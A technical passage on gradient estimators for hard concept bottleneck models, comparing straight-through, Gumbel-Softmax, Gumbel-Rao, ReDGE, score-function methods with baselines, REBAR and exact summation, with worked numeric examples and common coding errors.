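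The slope of the loss with respect to h is 18h − 6. It is −6 when h = 0 and 12 when h = 1. If the model samples h, the average slope is

(1 − p) × (−6) + p × 12 = −6 + 18p

This is negative whenever p is below 1/3, while the true difference is +3 at every p, so the remark does not hold in general. Including the sigmoid derivative does not change the sign, because p(1 − p) is positive.

The error also keeps training from reaching the lowest loss. The average update raises p when it is below 1/3 and lowers it when it is above, so training settles around p = 1/3. The expected loss there is 1 + 3p = 2, twice the loss with the unit off. With a threshold in place of sampling, h is 0 for every p below 0.5, and the slope of −6 pushes p up until the unit switches on. The slope of 12 then pushes p back down, so the unit keeps flipping on and off instead of staying off.

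The remark holds if the loss only rises, or only falls, as h goes from 0 to 1, because the slopes at both ends then have the same sign as the overall change in loss. In the counterexample, the loss falls until h = 1/3 and then rises, so the slope at h = 0 has the opposite sign to the overall change.

### When the estimator is safe

The estimator is exact when the loss is a linear function of the concept vector, because extrapolating linearly from one corner then gives the correct loss at all the others. If the loss in the running example were D₁ + 4D₃, its slopes would be (1, 0, 4) everywhere, and the straight-through formula would give the exact gradient, (−0.15, −0.39, 0.54), whichever value the model chose.

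This linear loss has the same values as (s − 1)² at all three one-hot vectors: 1, 0 and 4. The two losses differ only at blended vectors such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which the label predictor never receives in the forward pass of a hard bottleneck. The model therefore behaves identically under both, but the linear loss gives a perfect gradient, while the gradient of the squared loss favours the worst choice. The quality of the gradient thus depends on how the label predictor would behave on blended inputs. Liu and colleagues make the link to linearity precise by proving that the sampled version of the estimator is, on average, a first-order approximation of the exact gradient.

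Real label losses are curved, but some curvature does not harm the straight-through estimator. With a linear label predictor, two possible labels and a cross-entropy loss, switching on a yes/no concept always shifts the prediction towards the same label, whatever the other concepts are. The loss therefore either only rises or only falls as the concept switches on, so the straight-through gradient has the right sign for every concept. For a one-hot group, descent always raises the logit of the best value and lowers that of the worst.

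With three or more labels this guarantee disappears. Suppose a concept c gives three species the scores 0, c and 3c − 1, and the second species is correct. Switching the concept on raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.86 to 1.41, because it raises the third species' score more than the second's. But the slope at c = 0 is −0.11, so the estimator's update pushes the concept towards on. The CUB task has 200 species, and concepts that raise the correct species' score but raise a similar species' score even more are probably common. If the labels are numbers, such as a grade of arthritis, and the loss is a squared error, the estimator can overshoot, as in the running example.

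The danger shrinks as each concept's effect gets smaller, since almost any smooth loss is nearly linear over a short distance. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found the estimator less accurate in small networks with few units per layer, but it trained their large image classifier as well as a more careful method they had developed. A bottleneck with 112 concepts and modest weights is therefore a better candidate for the estimator than one with five concepts that each decide the label.

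Annotated concepts also have some protection that unannotated ones lack. In the running example, if the annotated value is the second, the concept loss has the gradient (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Adding it to the straight-through gradient with weight λ = 1 gives (1.4, −0.76, −0.64), so descent now raises the second logit most, and a single step of size 1 makes argmax choose it. With λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the sum is about (0.905, −0.067, −0.838), and the annotation has almost no influence. The two losses in this example are on different scales from those in a bird model, so the numbers do not transfer, but when λ is small the concept loss does little to correct the estimator's errors.

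### Implementation errors

The whole method depends on one line of code, and several small slips in that line leave the forward pass unchanged. The loss on the first batch then looks normal even though the gradient is wrong. On the running example, the variations behave as follows:

| Line for D | Forward value | Gradient for the logits |
|---|---|---|
| hard + probs − stopgrad(probs) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, −0.06, −0.84) |
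| hard + probs − probs | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| hard + stopgrad(probs) − probs | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.9, 0.06, 0.84) |
| hard + logits − stopgrad(logits) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −2, −6) |
| hard + probs | (1.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.09, −0.006, −0.084) |

Without stop-gradient, the two copies of the probabilities cancel in the backward pass too, so the concept predictor learns nothing from the label. Putting stop-gradient on the wrong copy reverses the sign of the gradient. In this example, the reversed gradient happens to push away from the worst choice, so a programmer who judges the code by one example could easily prefer the faulty line. Using logits instead of probabilities gives the cruder identity rule, which may be intentional. The last line harms interpretability most, because it passes graded values to the label predictor and the bottleneck is no longer hard.

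Other errors lie outside that line:

- **Softmax over the wrong values.** Each property needs its own softmax and its own argmax. One softmax over all the logits makes the beak colours compete with the wing patterns.
- **Softmax applied twice.** If the concept predictor already outputs probabilities, a second softmax flattens (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). The choice stays the same but the gradient changes.
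- **Two different sets of probabilities.** If the code computes "probs" twice with random noise or dropout, the copies do not cancel and the output is not one-hot.
- **Choosing the smallest value.** Some models pick the option with the lowest cost or distance. Raising a cost makes that option less likely, so the backward pass needs a minus sign. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* accordingly treats a cost-minimising solver as a negative identity.
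- **Reversed sampling.** To sample a yes/no concept, the code should output 1 when a uniform random number is below p. Bengio and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would give a probability of 1 − p, although their proof uses p.
- **Rounding.** Adding the probabilities to 1 and then subtracting them can leave a number very slightly different from 1. Computing probs − stopgrad(probs) first gives exactly zero and avoids this, which matters if later code tests whether a concept equals 1.

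A linear loss is a good test for most of these because the correct gradient is known in advance. With the loss D₁ + 4D₃ and the logits of the running example, correct code at temperature 1 returns the gradient (−0.15, −0.39, 0.54) for every choice in the forward pass.

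## Gumbel-Softmax sampling

When the straight-through estimator samples a concept value, its backward pass uses the derivative of the probabilities π, regardless of which value was sampled. Gumbel-Softmax makes the derivative depend on the sample by rewriting sampling as a calculation on the logits plus random noise, then smoothing that calculation.

Two groups published the method independently in November 2016. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) gave it its usual name. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) named the same distribution "Concrete", from "continuous" and "discrete".

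### Sampling by adding noise

The starting point is an older result, the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible value, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

g = −log(−log u)

This is Gumbel noise. Add it to the logits and take the argmax. The winner is an exact sample from the softmax probabilities.

In the running example, the logits are (0.916, 0.405, 0) and the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose the random numbers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The noise is (0.67, 0.37, −0.19) and the noisy logits are (1.59, 0.77, −0.19), so this draw selects the first value. Over many draws, the three values come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

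The trick works because −log u behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing that time by e^ℓ gives the event a rate of e^ℓ. The noisy logit ℓ + g is minus the logarithm of the divided time, so the largest noisy logit belongs to the event that happens first. In the example, the three events have rates of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, which gives 2.5/5, 1.5/5 and 1/5.

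The argmax still has a derivative of zero, so the trick alone does not help training. But all the randomness now sits in g, which does not depend on the network, and softmax can take the place of the argmax:

y_k = exp((ℓ_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + g_j)/τ)

The blend y approaches the one-hot sample as the temperature τ approaches 0, and equal shares across the categories as τ grows.

#### Binary concepts

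A yes/no concept needs only one noise term, because the difference between two Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. One random number u gives

L = log u − log(1 − u)

The hard sample is 1 if the noisy logit ℓ + L is positive and 0 otherwise, and the smooth version is σ((ℓ + L)/τ). For example, a logit of 1.5 for "yellow belly" corresponds to a probability p of 0.82. If u is 0.1, then L is −2.20 and the noisy logit is −0.70, so the hard sample is 0. The smooth value is 0.33 at a temperature τ of 1 and 0.20 at 0.5. The noisy logit is positive exactly when u is above 1 − p, here 0.18, so the hard sample is 1 in 82% of draws.

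### Passing a blend or a one-hot sample

The name covers two training methods. The fully soft version passes the blend y to the label predictor and uses ordinary backpropagation. The straight-through version passes the one-hot vector and uses the derivative of y in the backward pass:

```
g    = -log(-log(uniform(3)))
y    = softmax((logits + g) / tau)
hard = onehot(argmax(y))
D    = hard + y - stopgrad(y)
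```

Only the last line makes the bottleneck hard. Dividing by τ does not change which noisy logit is largest, so "hard" is an exact sample from π at any temperature, as Maddison and colleagues prove. In the straight-through version, the temperature therefore affects only the gradient. The forward and backward passes must use the same noise. If the code draws g twice, the gradient is computed for a different sample.

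For the draw above, the two versions give these gradients for the logits:

| Temperature | Blend y | Loss of the blend | Gradient, fully soft | Gradient, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.39, 0.33, 0.27) | 0.02 | (−0.03, 0.00, 0.03) | (0.18, 0.02, −0.20) |
| 1 | (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) | 0.17 | (0.30, −0.09, −0.21) | (0.73, −0.22, −0.51) |
| 0.5 | (0.82, 0.16, 0.02) | 0.59 | (0.58, −0.38, −0.20) | (0.75, −0.49, −0.26) |
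| 0.1 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | (0.01, −0.01, 0.00) | (0.01, −0.01, 0.00) |

The one-hot sample (1, 0, 0) has a loss of 1 at every temperature. The blend's loss is close to 1 only at low temperatures, where this draw gives almost no gradient.

Maddison and colleagues point out a theoretical advantage of the soft version. Its gradient is correct on average for the expected loss of the blends, although this differs from the hard model's loss. Nobody had shown that straight-through gradients are correct on average for any loss function.

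### The gap between soft training and hard testing

Training on blends can bring the loss to zero while the argmax stays wrong, which is easiest to see without noise. Passing (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gave a loss of only 0.01, but the argmax of the same probabilities has a loss of 1. More training does not close this gap. Gradient descent on the blended loss stops near (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), where the score is 1.00 and the loss is zero. Argmax still picks the first value, with a loss of 1, and no gradient remains to correct it. Sampling from these probabilities is worse, with an expected loss of about 1.4.

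Gumbel noise makes such finely tuned blends harder to use, because every draw shifts them. But at a high temperature, the network can offset the noise by making its logits larger. Suppose τ is 10 and the logits are (6.93, −10.99, 0). Without noise, dividing the logits by 10 gives a blend of about (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which has a score of 1. The noise is also divided by 10, so it shifts the blend much less, and the average training loss is about 0.01. A hard sample from the same logits is the first value 99.9% of the time, which gives a loss of 1. The correct value is the second, which has the lowest logit.

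Maddison and colleagues call this an "integrality gap". A hard choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, but a blend can carry more, and rounding loses the excess. They trained a network with binary units at a range of temperatures and measured its loss with blends and with rounded values. At the higher temperatures, the units settled on intermediate values and the rounded network did worse.

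How likely this is depends on where the blends fall. For a concept with a probability of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the smooth value σ(L) equals u, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. At lower temperatures the values cluster near 0 and 1, and at higher temperatures they cluster around 0.5, where the network can use them as a precise signal. The share of values between 0.1 and 0.9 is 98% at a temperature of 2, 80% at 1, 50% at 0.5 and 11% at 0.1.

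For n values, Maddison and colleagues prove that the distribution of blends has no peak in the interior of the simplex if the temperature is at most 1/(n − 1). This limit is 1 for a yes/no concept but only about 0.07 for the 15 belly colours in CUB. They consider the limit too cautious when n is large. In their experiments, the best temperature was 1 for four values and 2/3 for eight, and they suggest starting near 2/3.

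The straight-through version avoids the gap because its label predictor never receives a blend, but it is less clear whether it trains better models. Jang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with both versions and replaced the blends with one-hot vectors for testing. Soft training gave a lower test loss than straight-through when the network used ten-valued units to fill in the lower half of a digit (59.0 against 59.7), and also for an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it (101.5 against 107.8). Straight-through was more accurate at classifying digits with only 100 labelled examples (93.6% against 92.4%). Evidently, models trained on blends can still perform well with one-hot vectors, at least at the temperatures they used, which never fell below 0.5.

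These networks had no human-readable concepts. In a concept bottleneck, soft training also allows leakage like the fur-and-tail code, and the label predictor loses that information when the values become hard. This is a good reason to prefer the straight-through version for concept bottlenecks, even if its gradient is less accurate.

### What the temperature does to the gradient

*Beyond ReinMax* sums up the usual experience with the straight-through version: a lower temperature reduces bias and raises variance. The binary unit that defeated the plain straight-through estimator shows both effects. Its loss is 1 when it is off and 4 when it is on, with slopes of −6 and 12 at those two points. If the unit is on with probability 0.2, the exact gradient for its logit is 0.48. The plain estimator averages −0.38, which has the wrong sign. With Gumbel-Softmax the result depends on the temperature:

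| Temperature | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one draw | Standard deviation with Gumbel-Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 15.5 | 2.1 |

At a temperature of 1, the estimated gradient still has the wrong sign. At 0.01, the average estimate is almost exact, but individual samples vary so much that training would need thousands of them to find the gradient's direction reliably.

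Both effects come from near-ties, where the noisy logit is close to zero, the point at which the unit switches. At a low temperature, the derivative of the smooth value is close to zero everywhere else. Near the switching point, the unit is on about as often as it is off, so the two slopes count equally. Their mean is (−6 + 12)/2 = 3, which is the true change in loss. The plain estimator weights the slopes by how often the unit is on and off overall, so it gives the slope of −6 four times the weight of the slope of 12.

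The variance rises because the large gradients come from near-ties, which are rare. At a temperature of 0.01, about 97% of draws give a gradient smaller than 0.06, and the rest give very large ones.

The mean of the two end slopes is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other curved losses, the straight-through version keeps some bias even as the temperature approaches 0. The fully soft version's bias vanishes in that limit because its blends around a near-tie cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the slopes along the way add up to the true change in loss for any smooth loss function. The variance of both versions grows as the temperature falls.

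At high temperatures, by contrast, the gradients vary little from draw to draw. But in the soft version they are gradients of the loss for a model that passes on nearly equal shares of every value, and in the straight-through version they carry little information about which value the noise selected.

### Annealing

The common compromise is annealing, which starts with a high temperature and lowers it during training. Early on, the network is far from any good solution and gains more from steady gradients than from exact ones. Later the temperature falls, and the gradients come closer to those of the hard model. Jang and colleagues used the schedule

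τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt))

where t counts training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 7,000 steps with the larger r and 69,000 with the smaller. The floor keeps the variance from growing without limit.

There is little evidence that annealing matters. The same group found it unnecessary for completing digits, where they kept the temperature at 1. Maddison and colleagues kept every temperature fixed and did not find annealing important in their experiments. The case for annealing is weaker still in a hard concept bottleneck that uses the straight-through version, because the label predictor receives one-hot vectors from the first step and annealing changes only the balance between bias and variance.

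### Gumbel-Rao: averaging out the noise

Many noise vectors lead to the same one-hot sample. In the running example, the first value wins whether its noisy logit leads by 0.01 or by 5, and the loss and its slopes are the same in both cases. Only the derivative of the blend differs, which adds variance but no information about the loss.

*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) introduced Gumbel-Rao, which removes most of this variance. Gumbel-Rao samples the one-hot vector first and runs the label predictor once. It then draws several noise vectors that would all have produced the same sample, computes the derivative of the blend for each, and uses the mean in the backward pass. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, averaging over this noise leaves the mean of the gradient estimate unchanged and cannot raise its variance.

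Drawing noise that fits a known winner is easy with the waiting times. Let Z be the sum of e^ℓ over all values, which is 5 in the running example, and let the numbers E be independent waiting times with a rate of 1. If value i won, the noisy logits are

- for the winner: −log(E_i / Z)
- for every other value j: −log(E_j / e^(ℓ_j) + E_i / Z)

The first event happens at time E_i/Z and the others all happen later, so the winner's noisy logit is always the largest.

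The last column of the table above gives the standard deviation that remains after averaging over all the noise that fits the sample. At a temperature of 1, Gumbel-Rao hardly changes the standard deviation. At 0.01, it cuts it from 15.5 to 2.1, and the rest comes from the choice between on and off. This agrees with the original experiments on unsupervised parsing and autoencoders, where the gains were sometimes modest but were larger at low temperatures and with small batches.

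*Beyond ReinMax* reports that Gumbel-Rao is generally about three times slower than estimators that use a single noise vector. It also notes that public code ignores how the formulas for the noisy logits depend on ℓ, and treats this as a departure from the definition. But ignoring that dependence keeps the average gradients of Gumbel-Rao and ordinary Gumbel-Softmax equal, because ordinary Gumbel-Softmax also holds its noise fixed in the backward pass. Code can do this by computing the fitting noise, applying stop-gradient to it and then adding it to the logits.

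### Diffusion in place of Gumbel noise

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gumbel noise with a small diffusion process. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from Gaussian noise and remove it in steps. Each step needs a denoiser, a function that estimates the clean result from a noisy version. Image models use a large trained network for this, but for one-hot vectors the denoiser has an exact formula, a softmax applied to the sum of the logits and a multiple of the noisy vector. The paper's method, ReDGE, therefore doesn't need to train a denoiser.

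With a single step, the blend is just softmax(ℓ) and the method reduces to the plain straight-through estimator. With two steps, it depends on the noise level t₁ at which the second step starts, between 0 and 1. If t₁ is 0.5, the formulas simplify to

y = softmax(ℓ + π + ε)

where ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. Compared with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1, Gaussian noise has replaced Gumbel noise, and the probabilities themselves give the likelier values a further push. At a t₁ of 0.1, the sum inside the softmax becomes ℓ + 81π + 9ε, and the blend is usually almost one-hot. A low t₁ thus acts like a low temperature, and Gourevitch and colleagues prove that the derivative of the blend vanishes for almost every draw as t₁ approaches 0. They recommend three to five steps and a t₁ between 0.5 and 0.9.

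The hard version samples a one-hot vector from the final blend. With more than one step, this reproduces the original probabilities only approximately, unlike the Gumbel-max trick.

ReDGE has had mixed results so far. In one test, steering a weak Sudoku model with ReDGE raised the share of puzzles it solved from about 1% to 89%, compared with the mid-80s for the best existing estimators. When the puzzles had to be solved by gradient descent alone, without a trained model, ReDGE and Gumbel-Softmax both did worse than the best methods, which solved well over 90%. In steering an image generator towards a text prompt, ReDGE did about as well as the plain straight-through estimator, and both beat Gumbel-Softmax. For a concept bottleneck, ReDGE is an option to try when simpler methods fail.

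### Recipes in concept bottlenecks

Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the straight-through version for yes/no concepts in their stochastic model, which samples twice. The image network predicts an average logit for each concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. The model first draws a set of logits by adding correlated Gaussian noise to the averages. This step is smooth, so gradients pass through it without approximation. The model then uses logistic noise to turn each logit into a 0 or 1, and this second step needs the straight-through derivative.

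The model repeats this 100 times for each photograph, runs the label predictor on each set of hard concepts and averages the predicted probabilities. The baseline, an ordinary hard model, is also trained jointly with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax.

Taking 100 draws adds no more than 0.1% to the computation, because the image network runs only once per photograph and the label predictor is a single linear layer. The group used 10 draws for a dataset with 892 concepts to save memory. Averaging 100 independent gradients divides the standard deviation by ten. For the binary unit at a temperature of 0.5, that would reduce it from 2.0 to 0.2, a much larger reduction than Gumbel-Rao achieves with one sample. Gumbel-Rao is most useful when each run of the later network takes a lot of computation, which is rarely true of a label predictor that people are meant to read.

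The latent class model that Park published in November 2026 depends less on the estimator. It assigns each photograph a probability for each of K latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts such as "black wings and a black body". Within a class, the concepts are independent of one another. For each class, the model draws 10 sets of hard concepts with the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax and averages the label predictions. It then sums these averages, weighted by the class probabilities. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, a schedule Park takes from Vandenhirtz and colleagues.

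The sum covers every class, so the model never samples the class, and the gradient of the label loss reaches the class probabilities without a straight-through step. Only the concept probabilities within each class need the approximate derivative. The concept loss has an exact formula and needs no samples. However, computing time grows in proportion to K. At the largest setting Park tried, 200 classes, the label predictor processes 2,000 sets of concepts per photograph. With 10 classes, a training step for the concept layer takes two to three times as long as in an ordinary hard model.

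This division follows advice from Maddison and colleagues. When they introduced their relaxation, they advised that summing over the discrete choices exactly is always better than relaxing them if the sum is computationally feasible.

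## Score-function estimates and exact sums

Straight-through estimators, with or without Gumbel noise, rely on the slope of the label loss at a one-hot vector, which can be misleading. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that for common discrete variables, no reweighting of slopes gives the right gradient for every differentiable loss. Methods that are always unbiased have to use the losses of actual choices. An exact sum uses the loss of every choice, while a score-function estimate uses only the loss of the choice the model sampled.

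### Multiplying the loss by the score

The gradient of the expected loss is the sum of f_i × ∂π_i/∂ℓ_k over all values i. Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the terms are not weighted by probabilities. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∂π_i = π_i × ∂log π_i, so

∂E[f]/∂ℓ_k = Σ_i π_i × f_i × ∂log π_i/∂ℓ_k

This is an average over the model's own samples. The model can draw one value, compute its loss and multiply by the derivative of its log-probability, which statisticians call the score. Ronald Williams published the method for reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. With softmax, the score for logit k is D_k − π_k, and the estimate is

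estimate for logit k = f(D) × (D_k − π_k)

The running example has three possible estimates:

| Value drawn | Probability | Loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | (−2, −1.2, 3.2) |

The weighted average of the single-draw estimates is (−0.15, −0.39, 0.54), the exact gradient, but the individual estimates are far from it. In half of the draws, gradient descent would lower the first logit and raise the third, the opposite of what the exact gradient implies. The estimate for the third logit has a standard deviation of 1.33, compared with an exact value of 0.54.

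The formula contains no derivative of the label predictor, so the label predictor could be a decision tree or a list of rules, and the loss could be a count of mistakes. The loss's behavior on blended vectors doesn't matter either, so (s − 1)² and D₁ + 4D₃ give identical estimates. Bengio and colleagues point out that the concept units need only one number, the loss, and no backpropagation from later layers. *MuProp* treats not using the derivatives as a major deficiency, because they often contain useful information.

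In code, the estimate takes one extra term:

```
i     = sample(probs)
loss  = (dot(v, onehot(i)) - 1)^2
extra = stopgrad(loss - baseline) * log(probs[i])
total = loss + extra
```

The label predictor learns from "loss" and the concept predictor from "extra". Without stop-gradient, gradients from "extra" would also reach the label predictor, multiplying its total gradient by 1 + log π_i. That factor is negative when π_i is below 0.37, so training would increase the label predictor's loss on unlikely choices.

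### Baselines

Much of the scatter arises because losses are positive, so descent lowers the logit of whatever value the model drew, even a good one. It favors good values only because drawing a bad one lowers that value's logit more. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the loss lets a draw whose loss is below b raise its own logit. The average estimate stays the same because the scores average to zero.

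With the mean loss of 1.3 as the baseline, the three estimates become (−0.15, 0.09, 0.06), (0.65, −0.91, 0.26) and (−1.35, −0.81, 2.16). The variance, summed over the three logits, falls from 2.86 to 1.38. Bengio and colleagues show that for a binary unit the best constant baseline weights each loss by the squared score. The same calculation for all three logits gives a baseline of 1.57 here, which lowers the variance only slightly further, to 1.33.

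For a single binary unit, the best baseline removes the variance entirely. The unit on which the plain straight-through estimator failed has a loss of 1 when off and 4 when on, and is on with probability 0.2. Its exact gradient is 0.48. Without a baseline, the score-function estimate has a standard deviation of 1.36, about the same as Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1, whose average had the wrong sign. Using the mean loss of 1.6 as the baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.72. With a baseline of 3.4, the estimate is exactly 0.48 whether the unit is on or off.

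These constants are not known in advance. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping two running averages per unit, and the experiments in *MuProp* also train a small network to predict the baseline from the input, since some inputs have high losses whichever value is sampled. With several samples per photograph, each sample can use the average loss of the others as its baseline. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes this leave-one-out version, RLOO, which is also correct on average. Suppose two draws select the first and third values, with losses of 1 and 4. Each loss serves as the other's baseline, and the mean estimate is (−1.5, 0, 1.5), so a descent step makes the first value, which had the lower loss, more likely and the third less likely. If both draws select the same value, the estimate is zero.

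A constant baseline does not remove the noise that concepts add to each other's gradient estimates. Suppose n independent yes/no concepts each have a probability of 0.5 and each add the same amount to the loss when switched on. Each concept's estimate is computed from the total loss, so it includes the random effects of the other n − 1 concepts. With the best constant baseline, the standard deviation of one estimate is √(n − 1) times the gradient. For 112 concepts that is 10.5 times, and averaging 100 draws per photograph reduces it to about the size of the gradient. Since this loss is linear, the straight-through estimator would give the exact gradient from one draw.

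### Control variates and REBAR

A baseline is the simplest control variate, which is a quantity that is correlated with the estimate and has a known average. Subtracting the control variate from the estimate and adding back its average leaves the estimate's mean unchanged. If the control variate is scaled optimally and its correlation with the estimate is ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², according to *Beyond ReinMax*. A correlation of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the variance.

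*MuProp* uses a linear approximation of the loss around the average concept vector. The score-function term estimates only the part of the gradient that this approximation misses, and backpropagation supplies the rest. In the running example, this raises the total variance from 2.86 to 3.34, because the loss at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) slopes down towards the third value, where the true loss is 4. MuProp did better in published tests, in which networks with binary units filled in the lower half of a handwritten digit. With two layers of units, the test loss was 63.2 for the score-function estimator with baselines, 56.7 for MuProp and 56.1 for straight-through. With three layers, it was 100.6, 57.2 and 54.4. MuProp removed most of the score-function estimator's disadvantage, but straight-through, though biased, still did slightly better.

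REBAR takes its control variate from Gumbel-Softmax. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, evaluate the loss on three related vectors: the one-hot sample D, the blend y that the same noise produces, and a second blend ỹ from fresh noise that would also have led to D. The estimate is

[f(D) − ηf(ỹ)] × (D − π) + η × ∂f(y)/∂ℓ − η × ∂f(ỹ)/∂ℓ

where η sets the strength of the control variate. At a low temperature ỹ is close to D, so the bracket, which multiplies the noisy score, is small. The other two terms restore the average. In the last one, the derivative must include the way the fresh noise depends on the logits, so the stop-gradient that suits Gumbel-Rao code would be a mistake here.

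The estimate is correct on average at every temperature, so training can adjust the temperature and η only to lower the variance. Tucker and colleagues show the benefit of an unbiased estimate with one binary unit b and the loss (b − 0.45)², which is lowest when the unit is always off. Training with Gumbel-Softmax left the unit sometimes on, while training with any of the unbiased methods kept it off. A lower temperature would have fixed Gumbel-Softmax in this simple case. In larger networks with layers of 200 binary units, REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased methods tested. It takes about twice as much computation per step as a score-function estimate with a learned baseline, which could use the extra computation to draw a second sample. REBAR also loses the main convenience of REINFORCE, because it needs a label predictor that is differentiable and accepts blends.

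### REINFORCE for unannotated concepts

Havasi and colleagues used the plain score-function estimator for the binary concepts that they add when the concept list is incomplete. During training, the label predictor receives the annotated concepts at their true values, together with sampled values z of the unannotated ones. Only z needs a gradient from the label. The gradient of the average probability of the right label is

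average over draws of: p(label | concepts, z) × ∂log p(z | photograph)

They chose REINFORCE because it is unbiased and, in their experience, works well when z has few dimensions. They used 100 unannotated concepts for the birds and 20 for MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records from which the model predicts a patient's early-warning score. Using more concepts brought no significant improvement. Only 20 counts as fairly few dimensions. In the additive example above, the noise in one draw would be 4.4 times the gradient for 20 concepts and 9.9 times for 100.

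Their objective is the logarithm of the average probability, so its gradient is the expression above divided by that average, which the model also has to estimate. A ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased, although the bias shrinks as the number of draws grows. If the numerator and denominator use the same single draw, the probability of the label cancels out and z gets no training signal from the label. This objective therefore needs several draws per photograph, whereas for the ordinary expected loss extra draws only reduce noise.

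The extra draws added little time where the image network accounted for most of the computation. An epoch on the bird photographs took 83.2 seconds without the unannotated concepts and 83.7 with them. On the hospital records, where all the networks are small, the time rose from 173 to 309 seconds. These timings are approximate.

### Summing over every choice

For one concept with a few values, no estimator is necessary. The program runs the label predictor on each one-hot vector, weights the losses by the probabilities and backpropagates through the weighted sum:

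```
total = sum(probs[i] * f(onehot(i)) for i in values)
```

Summing over every value of a concept gives the exact gradient, with no noise and no temperature. *Beyond ReinMax* calls this impractical because it takes one evaluation of the loss per value, but the networks in that paper are large. In a concept bottleneck, only the small label predictor has to run once per value, so CUB's 15 belly colours would take 15 passes through it.

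The number of combinations doubles with each added yes/no concept. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and the 112 in CUB have 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33. A computer that tried a billion billion combinations per second would need about 165 million years for one photograph.

Sometimes algebra does the sum. If the label is a number, the label predictor is linear and the loss is a squared error, then

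expected loss = (average score − correct label)² + variance of the score

In the running example, this is 0.01 + 1.29 = 1.30. The first term is the soft bottleneck's loss, and the second is the penalty it leaves out. For independent yes/no concepts with weights w_j, the variance is the sum of w_j² × p_j(1 − p_j), so one pass gives the exact gradient for all 112 concepts. A model that predicts arthritis grade with a linear final layer could use this formula instead of an estimator. The formula does not apply to cross-entropy, where softmax mixes the concepts together.

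*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a 2019 method that sums over the most probable values exactly and estimates the remainder without bias. For many yes/no concepts, a program can sample them all, then flip each in turn and measure the change in loss. The gradient estimate for concept j is p_j(1 − p_j) times the difference between the loss with the concept on and the loss with it off, with the other concepts kept at their sampled values. This takes 113 passes for 112 concepts and is correct on average. In the additive example, the estimate has no noise because the effect of flipping one concept doesn't depend on the other 111.

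#### Latent classes

Park's latent class model makes part of the sum manageable by changing how the concepts depend on one another. Because the concepts are independent within each class, their joint distribution is a sum of K products, weighted by the class probabilities π_k:

p(concepts | photograph) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j p(concept j | class k, photograph)

For the label loss, the same rearrangement turns one sum over 2^112 combinations into K averages, one per class. Each average still covers 2^112 combinations, so the model still needs samples and a straight-through derivative within each class. The label loss gradient as a whole is therefore biased, and even the part for the class probabilities varies with the samples.

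A fairly short sum was enough. Park used 892 concepts for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Label accuracy was 35.8% with one class, 38.6% with 10 and 40.2% with 200. The gain cannot be credited to better gradients alone, because with one class the model also loses its ability to represent related concepts.

### Straight-through as approximate inference

*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming system for gradient estimation and derives most of the methods so far from one construction. The construction starts from the definition of a derivative, comparing the loss from a run of the model with the current probabilities to the loss from a run with slightly different ones. Independent runs would differ mostly by chance, so the system couples them by making them share their randomness. It then holds the first run fixed and uses standard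 methods of probabilistic inference to work out how the second could differ.

Take a yes/no concept whose probability rises from p to p + Δ, and suppose the first run drew "off". One valid coupling keeps the second run "off" with weight 1 − Δ and switches it "on" with weight Δ. The average change in loss is then Δ × (loss when on − loss when off), and dividing by Δ gives the exact derivative with respect to p. (If the first run drew "on", the switch to "off" has the weight −Δ. Negative weights are legitimate here because the averages still come out right.)

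With many concepts, evaluating every possible switch gives the flipping method above, and choosing one switch at random gives BitFlip1, a noisier version that needs less computation. The straight-through estimator uses the same coupling but replaces the two possible outcomes with their mean, so the second run's concept has the value Δ. All of the bias comes from computing the label predictor's loss at this mean instead of averaging the losses of the two outcomes. For the binary unit with losses of 1 and 4, the correct change is 3Δ, but the loss at the mean changes by (3Δ − 1)² − 1, or about −6Δ for a small Δ, which is the misleading slope from earlier.

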